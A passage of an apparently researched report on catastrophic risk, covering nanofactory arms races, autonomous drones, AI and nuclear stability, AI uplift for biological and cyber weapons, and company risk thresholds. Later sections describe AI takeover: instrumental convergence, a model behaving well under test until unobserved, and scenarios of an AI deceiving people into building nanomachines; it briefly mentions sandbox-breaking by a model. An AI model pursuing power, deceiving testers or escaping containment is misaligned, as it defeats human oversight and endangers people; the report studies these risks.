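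Energy would also limit how fast nanofactories could multiply. Phoenix and Treder reported an estimate that a simple nanofactory would use about 200 kilowatt-hours for every kilogram it made. A one-kilogram factory that copied itself in three hours would therefore draw about 67 kilowatts, as much as several dozen homes. After 20 doublings, or two and a half days, there would be about a million factories, and they would need roughly twice as much electricity as Britain uses on average. Production could not go on doubling every three hours, but a million factories could make about 8,000 tonnes of products a day, so existing power stations could still support a formidable arsenal.

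From then on, growth would depend on how quickly the factories could build new sources of power. Suppose that they made solar collectors, and that each square metre supplied one kilowatt-hour a day, about as much as a good solar panel does now. The doubling time would then depend on the collector's weight:

| Weight of one square metre | Time to collect the energy for another |
|---|---|
| 10 kilograms, similar to many of today's panels | more than 5 years |
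| 80 grams, like office paper | 16 days |
| 20 grams | 4 days |

Phoenix and Treder suggested that a factory and everything it needed might double in as little as a few days, though they called this speculation. By this rough calculation, doubling that fast would require collectors about a quarter as heavy as paper, even without counting the factories. Collectors as heavy as paper would still allow a very unstable race, because with a doubling time of 16 days, a three-month lead would give an advantage of about fifty to one. With today's panels, the same lead would give almost no advantage. Energy limits would therefore rule out the fastest version of Gubrud's race, but a slower version could also be dangerous.

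If one country had an overwhelming lead, others might give in without a fight. Gubrud wrote that a country completely at the mercy of a stronger one may seek an accommodation, and that threats usually make relations more hostile when the two sides are evenly matched. But weaker countries sometimes fight anyway. In 1991 Iraq fought the United States and its allies despite being outnumbered and a generation behind in technology, and Ukraine has fought a much larger Russia since 2022.

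### Military nanotechnology as it exists

In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Jürgen Altmann (2005), a physicist at the University of Dortmund, examined military work on nanotechnology. He found that the United States spent four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined, and that its armed forces received a quarter to a third of the federal nanotechnology budget. Much of the work was basic research on electronics, materials and biology, and he expected most applications to take ten years or more.

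Altmann described molecular assemblers as a visionary idea, but most of the risks he identified do not depend on them. Smaller computers, stronger materials and better batteries could be enough to produce small robots, cheap satellites and weapons without metal parts. He thought that armed autonomous systems in particular could reduce military stability, and that all the applications could lead to arms races and spread to other countries.

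He therefore proposed preventive arms control, in which governments agree limits before a weapon is in service. He recommended limits in seven areas:

- a ban on scattered sensors smaller than several centimetres;
- no development of small arms and ammunition without metal, and an updated treaty on conventional forces;
- a ten-year moratorium on non-medical changes to soldiers' bodies;
- a ban on armed autonomous systems or, failing that, a human decision before any weapon fires;
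- a general ban, with very few exceptions, on mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres;
- a ban on weapons in space;
- stronger conventions against chemical and biological weapons.

The chance to set such limits can pass quickly, as the proposal on small machines shows. Shops now sell drones of that size to hobbyists, and soldiers use them in large numbers, so a ban would have to remove a common product from the market.

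Altmann expected nanotechnology to make no marked difference to nuclear weapons, while Gubrud could easily imagine arsenals of millions of warheads. They disagreed because they had different kinds of nanotechnology in mind. Even a perfect assembler could only rearrange atoms, so it could not turn ordinary materials into uranium. It might make mining and enrichment equipment much cheaper, but Altmann was mainly considering technologies that could not do even that.

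The dramatic changes that some had predicted were slow to appear. In 1995 David Jeremiah, a retired American admiral, told a Foresight Institute conference that military uses of nanotechnology had even greater potential than nuclear weapons to change the balance of power. Nearly twenty years later, Kosal (2014), in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, cited that claim and wrote that a new class of weapons able to alter the geopolitical landscape "remains to be realized". Her study, written for a US military research programme, was mainly about Russian nanotechnology policy, and she made the remark in introducing the problem and did not test it. It is still a fair description of the record, and nobody has since built the self-copying factory that Gubrud's argument requires.

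### Autonomous weapons

Gubrud thought that AI alone could create much the same dangers, even if assemblers proved unworkable. He argued that a fully automated production system could potentially build a copy of itself, though ordinary factories would do this much more slowly than molecular machines. The worst case he could think of was for molecular manufacturing to arrive at the same time as advanced AI, or after it, because governments would then have the least time to adjust. AI has since advanced much faster than molecular manufacturing, so the second possibility now looks more likely than it did in 1997.

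The war in Ukraine offers a partial test of his ideas about cheap, numerous weapons. Russia and Ukraine each report making more than a million drones a year. Most have a human pilot, but some can steer themselves over the last part of the flight when jamming cuts the radio link. Autonomy is attractive to both sides because a drone that needs no link is harder to jam. People still assemble the drones from purchased parts, and output grows with money, workers and imports, so the war provides evidence about mass production but not about factories that build more factories.

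Cheap drones can also threaten nuclear forces. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred small drones into Russia in lorries and launched them at several air bases, destroying or damaging bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Gubrud had imagined a similar attack, in which sabotage devices crossed a border undetected and disabled an enemy's arsenal before it could respond. Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Its land-based missiles and submarines were intact, so its leaders had no need to use those weapons before losing them. This one case is reassuring, but a larger attack on every part of a nuclear force would put leaders under much greater pressure.

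Governments have made little progress on rules for autonomous weapons. *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022), a study from a peace research institute in Hamburg, described the UN negotiations as stuck, partly because the great powers wanted the weapons for themselves. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, for further consultations, which took place in New York in May 2025. The main expert group in Geneva has until the end of 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible agreement. It works by consensus, so any one country can block a result.

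Even with an agreement, compliance would be difficult to verify. A drone that requires a human command may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the requirement. Inspectors would find it easier to count weapons. Gubrud thought countries could let one another monitor their territory for large-scale production, since he considered the quantity of weapons the most threatening part of a build-up. He warned that this arrangement would probably collapse in a serious crisis unless governments had already stopped threatening one another with force.

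### AI and nuclear stability

The Hamburg study is useful because its researchers asked separately about arms races and crises. In the autumn of 2021 they asked 30 experts to score twelve emerging military technologies for their effects up to 2040. Four were uses of AI, and the others included hypersonic missiles, anti-satellite weapons and synthetic biology, but not molecular manufacturing. For most questions, the experts scored from zero to five how much each technology might improve matters and, separately, how much it might make them worse.

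Favaro and colleagues defined stability more narrowly than Gubrud did. For them, arms race stability meant that countries had no incentive to increase or improve their nuclear forces, and crisis stability meant that countries had no incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The questions were mainly about the United States and its two largest nuclear rivals, Russia and China.

The experts expected AI in weapons, cyber operations and information warfare to weaken both kinds of stability. They thought information warfare especially dangerous in a crisis, because false reports could divide a leader's advisers over what to believe, while an alarmed public might push the leader to act quickly. They expected AI in weapons to encourage arms racing partly because of a belief that such weapons would outperform human soldiers. This belief could start a race even if it was wrong.

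By contrast, they expected AI in command, intelligence and surveillance to strengthen both kinds of stability on balance, although its positive and negative scores were close. Better analysis could give leaders a clearer picture and reduce the chance that a war would escalate by mistake. For example, an early-warning system could recognise a false alarm.

The same technology could also make a first strike more attractive. A system that finds hidden missile launchers helps its owner avoid surprises, but also helps it destroy the launchers. The country with the launchers may then fear losing them and feel pressure to fire early. All 30 experts came from western Europe or North America, and Favaro and colleagues note that many effects the experts considered stabilising would strengthen the United States and its allies. Experts in Moscow or Beijing might have scored American surveillance very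 differently.

Putting AI into early warning or nuclear command creates new ways for equipment to fail and operators to make mistakes, and rivals may misjudge what each other's systems will do. Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another country, so a warning system may have too few real examples to learn from. Its designers would have to train and test it on simulations, which might leave out the kind of unusual event that causes a false alarm. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement leaves room for AI in the steps before that decision, and a leader who has ten minutes to judge a computer's warning may have only limited control.

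The survey has other weaknesses. Favaro and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts are often poor at forecasting, and they present their results as a record of opinion. The experts expected all twelve technologies to be ready for use by 2040, perhaps partly because the questions stopped at that year. They answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before the rapid advances in AI that followed. Their scores are better evidence of how AI might affect a crisis than of how likely a crisis is.

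### From a great war to extinction

All of this evidence concerns how wars start and spread, whereas Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends on their outcome. The Hamburg researchers did not ask whether any technology could kill everyone. They cite simulations in which even a limited regional nuclear war kills millions, disrupts the climate and causes mass starvation, but such a war would not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's standard.

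AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe without any new weapon, by making an all-out nuclear war with existing arsenals more likely. The outcome would then depend on how severely, and for how long, the nuclear winter disrupted the climate and food supplies.

Molecular manufacturing could make such a war worse by increasing the number of warheads. Gubrud put the number of nuclear explosives made since 1945 at about 125,000 and the largest stockpile at any one time at close to 50,000. A war fought with millions of warheads, or with devices built to spread radioactivity over whole regions, could do far more lasting damage. A country would still need a reason to build so many. Gubrud suggested that nanomachines might be especially sensitive to radiation, so each side might stockpile nuclear weapons to use against the other's machines, and people would be among the incidental victims.

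To cause extinction, conventional drones would have to pursue people everywhere and keep doing so after the governments that sent them had collapsed. But an army can defeat its enemy without hunting down every civilian, and countries outside the war would have no reason to let its drones in. The drones used in Ukraine could not cause extinction, because they depend on people to build, charge and launch them. A fully automated system that could mine, manufacture and fight might carry on without people, but someone would first have to build it without a reliable way to stop it.

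## AI that helps people create weapons

Most research on how AI could help people make weapons concerns biology, because a contagious pathogen multiplies in the people it infects. An attacker would need to make only the first batch, unlike with an army of drones. AI can also help with chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

People who worry that AI will help create weapons make two claims, which need different evidence. One is that AI lets people with little training make weapons that experts already know how to make. The other is that AI lets skilled teams invent new weapons.

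Inventing new weapons matters more for extinction, because known diseases can kill enormous numbers of people without killing everyone, and a weapon that could kill everyone would probably have to be new. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives an estimate of five to eight million Aztec deaths from smallpox in 1519 and 1520, when the disease reached people with no previous exposure to it. That was one of the worst disasters in history, but it was not existential in Bostrom's sense.

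### Known weapons in unskilled hands

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they measure uplift with written tests and harmless substitute tasks.

Written tests suggest that AI can help novices a great deal. SecureBio, a non-profit in Massachusetts, wrote 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took, while novices with AI scored 28 per cent. The latest models in May 2026 scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. The novices may have scored lower than these models because they used older ones, asked poor questions or rejected good answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, describes a study with eight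 sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

Laboratory work has given a much less dramatic result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In the summer of 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used was harmless. Nobody taught the volunteers the techniques, and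 the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed it, as did five without it (6.6 per cent). On one of the three tasks, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the group without AI, though chance could plausibly explain the gap. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

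The main comparison is very imprecise because so few people finished. It is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter and with AI multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the chance of completing three tasks is the product of the chances for each. If each were 40 per cent, only about 6 per cent of people would complete all three, and one or two lucky participants could change the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish. With the numbers they got, they would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

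The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated the effect on a typical task of this kind at about 1.4 times, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best single estimate of laboratory uplift available, but they turned to it only after the planned comparison had proved too weak. A very large average effect is unlikely for these people and these models, and there may have been no benefit at all.

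#### Why the AI did not help more

One explanation is tacit skill, which people gain by practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe what healthy cells look like, but a beginner may still not recognise them. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to perform a task by hand.

Bad advice was another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models were often wrong. If poor manual skill were the main barrier, a better chatbot would help only a little, but if the advice was at fault, each new generation of models might remove more of the problem. A chart with the analysis shows the accuracy of the advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026,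 but this does not show that novices would do better in a laboratory.

New trials take a long time to arrange. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, reports that this one took four people more than a year, and that good staff were harder to find than money. Models improve faster than that, so each trial is likely to describe models that developers have already replaced. The volunteers in 2025 mostly used models that were several generations old by the end of 2026.

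#### Experts and determined attackers

The trial also provides little evidence about people with training. A novice often cannot tell a good answer from a bad one or think of the right follow-up question, whereas an expert can discard the mistakes and keep what is useful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that experts in neighbouring fields might use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist or microbiologist who wanted to cause harm could therefore gain more from AI than a beginner.

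Some evidence that skilled users are interested in using AI to develop weapons appeared in September 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* reports that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. This evidence depends on Anthropic's interpretation of what its users were doing, and legitimate research on dangerous diseases can involve similar questions.

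Some other features of the trial made the volunteers' task easier than an attacker's, and others made it harder. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to find. But the volunteers worked alone for only eight weeks, and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A patient group would not have these restrictions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figure as an estimate of the worst case.

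Few people both want to carry out such an attack and have the ability. David Manheim, a risk researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it. Those who do rarely have deep biological knowledge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give the ability to people who have the motive. The added risk depends on how much AI raises the chance that the whole project succeeds. When attacks are rare, multiplying each attempt's chance of success by 1.4 adds about as much risk as a 40 per cent rise in the number of people trying. A tenfold increase in the chance of success would be far more serious, and so would a tool that encouraged attempts by people who would otherwise have thought it hopeless.

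### New weapons from skilled teams

The best-known early warning that AI could help invent weapons came from chemistry. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes how a small drug company set its design software to seek poisonous molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, the software listed about 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and unfamiliar molecules that it predicted would be even more poisonous. The researchers did not make any of them.

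The study attracted a lot of attention because it was so easy to do, but it produced only a list of predictions. To make a weapon, someone would still have to find out which molecules were as toxic as predicted, which were stable and which were possible to make. Chemical weapons are also unlikely to cause human extinction, since a poison does not multiply after release and the attacker must produce enough for every victim.

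AI in biology has since moved from making predictions to helping create working organisms. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed *E. coli*. Viruses of this type attack bacteria, not people. The models used learn from genomes as chatbots learn from text.

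Several experts who spoke to *The New York Times* were more worried about such specialised models than about chatbots, according to enikos.gr. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited". A relatively small specialised model with the right biological data can produce new designs, which weakens the reassurance that only a company with a huge data centre can train a dangerous AI system.

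A virus that kills bacteria is still very different from a weapon against people. Researchers can add a new virus to bacteria in a dish and soon see whether it works, but they have no comparable way to learn how a new human disease would spread through a city, and natural diseases offer only a partial guide.

### The developers' thresholds

AI companies test new models for both kinds of danger and publish the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are called High and Critical. *CB Threat Models* summarizes CB-1, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes CB-2.

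| Company | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2: the model can replace the world-leading specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon from start to finish |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives people with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do all the work without people |

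In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all increased their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models could help people with little scientific training create weapons. Anthropic has since treated its leading models as having reached CB-1, and OpenAI has treated its own as High. The companies apply the safeguards once they cannot rule out the danger, without waiting for proof, so Hong and colleagues' modest result does not contradict them.

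Neither company says a model has reached its higher biological threshold, but Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall below it. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but that this was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A month later it placed Claude Opus 5 in the same class, at CB-1 and below CB-2.

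The wording of the company's CB-2 threshold therefore matters a great deal. According to ConductAtlas, the threshold used to cover models that could help expert-backed teams with moderate resources. In 2026 Anthropic changed it to cover models that could replace world-leading specialists through the whole process. Anthropic calls this a clarification. But under the new wording, a model that could save a capable team months of work without replacing its best scientist would fall below the threshold.

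#### What the latest cards report

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again judged that it fell short of CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, quotes the main evidence. Teams of experts used the model on demanding research problems, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 16 people who worked on the virus problem, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

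But none of the teams' reports, for this model or earlier ones, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and doing calculations, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. The exercise suggests that teams using the model worked much faster but produced plans that experts would not expect to succeed. Participants are also unreliable judges of what they could have done without a tool they have just used.

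Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but complains that the company has not made clear what score would have changed it. He expects a series of small improvements to eventually lead to a sudden jump, and doubts this method would detect it in advance.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes a model for approved biology laboratories. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 is the same model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, with different limits on what it will answer. On one test of risky biological knowledge, Astra refused 29.2 per cent of the questions and answered 63.3 per cent correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4 per cent and answered 78.3 per cent correctly. Some of Astra's lower score therefore came from refusing questions it could have answered.

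To account for refusals, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts each one as a correct answer. Scored this way, GPT-Rosalind-6 reached 85 per cent, above the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, and it passed the threshold on three of four such tests. OpenAI kept the model at High, one level below Critical. The company says the tests measure particular skills and do not fully assess the harm a model could do.

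#### Who has checked

The companies make these judgements about their own products, and outsiders have checked only parts of them. SecureBio ran one of the biological tests on Astra. In October OpenAI lowered the published score from 61.6 to 59.2 per cent because Astra could search the web during the test and the models it was compared with could not. Readers could not have made this small correction themselves.

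The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) mentions their work in connection with unsafe behaviour by the model itself, which is a different question from whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

Other reviewers have worked from the published documents. MCNAIR, a group that examined the public evidence on the earlier Mythos 5.1, found that the CB-2 decision depended mostly on evaluations carried out by people, which can capture more of real research than a quiz can but which outsiders can't easily repeat. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, assessed how open and verifiable the card was but did not test the models.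 The finding that no model has reached CB-2 is therefore an informed company opinion with limited outside support. The companies have a commercial reason to reach it, although they have also published results that cast doubt on it.

### Attacks on computers

AI has advanced furthest as a weapon in cyber security, where a model can work directly on its target and see at once whether an attack has succeeded. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in this field. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that a model qualifies if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

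In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version for vetted security workers. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI says it found 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, although Mozilla, which makes Firefox, did classify the 81 flaws as serious.

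The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides a more independent measure. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that leading models could complete about half of the Institute's apprentice-level tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the Institute tested the first model that could complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. The length of tasks that models could finish alone, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026 the Institute was reporting faster progress than its earlier trend.

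It has also tested models on whole attacks. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview a simulated company network that took 32 steps to take over fully, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and was the first to succeed at all. The network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result shows what a model might do to a poorly guarded company, but not to a well-guarded one.

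Even a far more capable model would be unlikely to cause extinction by attacking computers alone. An attack on software harms people indirectly, by stopping the machines and services they depend on. A long failure of electricity, water treatment and food distribution could kill a very large number of people. But for everyone to die, the failures would have to reach every country, including places that depend little on computers, and last despite attempts at repair. People can disconnect equipment, run some of it by hand and replace the rest. The attack would also tend to destroy the networks it needed to continue.

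Defenders can use the same models. A Mozilla engineer quoted by Help Net Security says successive Claude models have left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox to find. Some defenders benefit more than others, because a browser can update itself within days, while a hospital or waterworks may keep old software for years.

Cyber attacks are more likely to contribute to extinction by leading to another catastrophe than by killing people directly. An attacker might interfere with nuclear warning systems during a crisis and trigger a nuclear war, or steal a powerful AI model and run it without safeguards, which could help someone build a weapon.

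### Many inventions at once

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse are less concerned with any single weapon than with how quickly new ones could appear. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that AI's total capacity for intellectual work is growing more than 500 times as fast. They argue that once AI can do most of what researchers do, a century of technological progress could take less than a decade.

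Several of the weapons that the earlier authors in this report considered separately could then be developed within a short period. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss new biological weapons, swarms of tiny drones, much larger nuclear arsenals and atomically precise manufacturing.

Institutions would not speed up to keep pace with faster invention. Governments opened the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bomb. If invention ran ten times as fast, the same amount of technical change would take a little over two years. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would correspond to about 31 hours. Leaders would also face several such problems at once, and a mistake over any one of them might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

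MacAskill and Moorhouse also give a reason to expect AI to arrive before molecular manufacturing, the order Gubrud feared most, because AI would make molecular manufacturing possible.

Some evidence supports the first step of the argument. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in late 2026 that AI was making AI research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. That is a large speedup, but well short of ten times. AI researchers can also run most of their experiments on computers, so the estimate is probably a poor guide to how much AI could speed up work with cells, metals or explosives.

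### What could slow invention down

Physical experiments are the main difficulty. Suppose that a share *w* of a project's time goes on physical work that AI cannot speed up, and that AI makes the rest *s* times faster. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

However much faster thinking becomes, overall progress can speed up by a factor of at most 1/*w*, where *w* is the share of the original time spent on physical work. If physical work takes half the time, even instant thinking would only double the pace. A century of progress could fit into ten years only if physical work took up no more than a tenth of the original time.

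A chemistry project by Google DeepMind and the Polish company Molecule.one shows the limit in practice. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, an AI system planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes and a robotic laboratory carried them out. Most reactions did not give the desired result at first. Chemists discovered that some starting materials were incompatible and helped the system correct its plan. The project took 31 days and produced 52 compounds. Planning took less than a thousandth of that time, so a faster planner would have saved almost no time.

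The share *w* is not fixed, however. Robots can run hundreds of experiments side by side, simulations can replace some of them, and good scientists need fewer experiments because they choose better ones. AI is not yet good at choosing experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 points in their work and asked the agents what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The criteria follow what each laboratory decided, so a sensible alternative could lose marks. One-sentence hints also showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it, a weakness that better training might fix.

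Another doubt is whether AI can have original ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents each produced a study, mostly about AI itself. Only 20 per cent of the studies introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of human papers. But that 20 per cent still amounts to about 187 studies, completed in 12 weeks. If novel studies are rare but quick to produce, a developer can get more of them by running more agents, provided that somebody can pick out the good ideas.

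Getting materials is a separate obstacle that AI does little to remove. A lone attacker has to buy equipment and supplies from companies that may check their customers. Governments face this obstacle least, since many already own the laboratories and stocks they would need.

Weapon makers also want to know that their weapon works, but testing takes time and can attract attention. Sometimes good theory makes a test unnecessary. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the complete design because its scientists trusted their calculations. They insisted on testing the more complicated plutonium bomb first. Nobody can calculate with similar confidence how a new disease would behave in a human population. An attacker who did not care about the result might release one anyway, though most such attempts would probably fail.

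A lack of tacit skill holds back beginners more than experienced teams. A state programme could combine experienced staff with AI that reads, calculates and plans for them. The risk that governments will invent new weapons is therefore harder to dismiss than the risk that a lone amateur will build one with a chatbot, although the only randomized laboratory trial studied amateurs.

These obstacles also differ so much between fields that the weapons MacAskill and Moorhouse describe might not all arrive together. Software attacks need almost no physical work and have already improved sharply. New biological designs need laboratories, but in simple cases the results come back quickly. Molecular manufacturing still needs the most physical work, so it would probably come last unless AI found a much shorter route than any Drexler or his critics have described.

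## AI that seeks weapons for its own ends

A state programme or a lone amateur has a reason to want a weapon, but nobody has such a reason in Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device. Bostrom did not explain in 2002 how a computer program would get the physical power to do this. When he and others later tried to explain it, they often turned to nanotechnology, which combined nanotechnology and machine intelligence in a single scenario.

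The argument has five premises:

1. A superintelligence has goals that conflict with human survival.
2. It would be more likely to achieve those goals if people could no longer oppose it.
3. It can design a weapon powerful enough to end that opposition.
4. It can get the weapon built.
5. People, and any other AI systems on their side, fail to stop it.

The conclusion depends on all five steps being true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of disaster would be about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be about 3 per cent. Yudkowsky has warned against careless use of this arithmetic, because people tend to forget that there may be other routes to the same result and to underestimate how likely the later steps are given the earlier ones. A system that could design the weapon, for instance, would probably also be good at getting it built.

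### Why a machine might have a motive

Bostrom defends the first premise with his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A system could be brilliant at physics and have no goal except to calculate more digits of pi. This shows that a superintelligence could have dangerous goals, but not that it probably would.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human taste. Evolution favoured people who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants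 invented sweeteners with almost no energy. A trained system might likewise end up with goals that match its developers' wishes in training and diverge from them later.

The comparison with evolution has an obvious weakness, because nobody checked evolution's results, while developers can test a system thousands of times, study its internal workings and retrain it. But tests mostly reveal behaviour, and a system capable enough to recognise a test might behave well until it no longer had to. Good test results are therefore still evidence of safety, but weaker evidence for a very capable system than for a simple one.

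The second premise could be true even if the system does not hate people. Whatever a system's final goal, it will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and has more resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. People might interfere with these aims by switching the system off, changing its goals or building a rival. They also take up space and materials. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in his chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks* that people are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

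Drexler used the first of Bostrom's ideas to argue against the second. In a long 2019 report, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that if any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a limited one. For example, a translation system receives a text, produces another text and stops. Deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering would improve the translation without giving the system any plan for the world. On this view, power-seeking comes from open-ended goals, which developers can choose not to give their systems.

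They may not make that choice. A company would pay a great deal for a system that could run a business for months with little supervision, though Drexler thought that agents with broad goals offered "no compelling value" over a collection of specialised services. Four years later, he judged that his general model fitted the AI of the time "quite well", though language models had developed very differently from what he expected. Since then, developers have worked hard on agents that can carry out long tasks alone, which he had considered unnecessary.

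The motive would also depend on timing. Today people run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips. An AI system would soon stop working if it killed them all, so it would have a strong reason to keep them alive until robots could do the same work. The second premise is therefore much weaker for the next few years than for a world of fully automated industry.

### Nanotechnology as a fast route to physical power

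In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagined a mind that thought a million times as fast as a human. To such a mind, a two-day wait for a parcel would feel like about 5,500 years, so it would look for what he called "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the physical world at a speed closer to its own.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the system first learns to predict how proteins fold. It then orders custom-made biological molecules from commercial laboratories and pays someone to combine them, or tricks someone into doing it. This produces simple molecular machines that can follow instructions and build better ones, until the system has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought this might take about a week. He chose nanotechnology because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts, and an AI with it would not need robot armies or blackmail.

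Yudkowsky offered this as an illustration and admitted that he did not know what a much cleverer mind would do. Whatever the details, he thought AI designers should assume that their system could become all-powerful, just as an engineer designs a bridge for heavier loads than it will probably carry. If the system would hurt people in that case, the design is wrong. This is a sensible rule for designers, but it is not evidence that any AI system would have such power.

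Events have partly tested the first step, protein folding. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well, and many research groups have had its predictions for years, but nobody has used them to build a general assembler. AlphaFold only predicts structures, so it could not have carried out the rest of the plan. Still, predicting those structures left much more of the problem unsolved than Yudkowsky's timetable implied.

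Bostrom set out a fuller version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which includes Yudkowsky's scenario as an example. He divides a takeover into four phases, as the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises them:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI", which becomes steadily better at improving itself.
2. It takes over most of the work of its own improvement, and its abilities rise very quickly.
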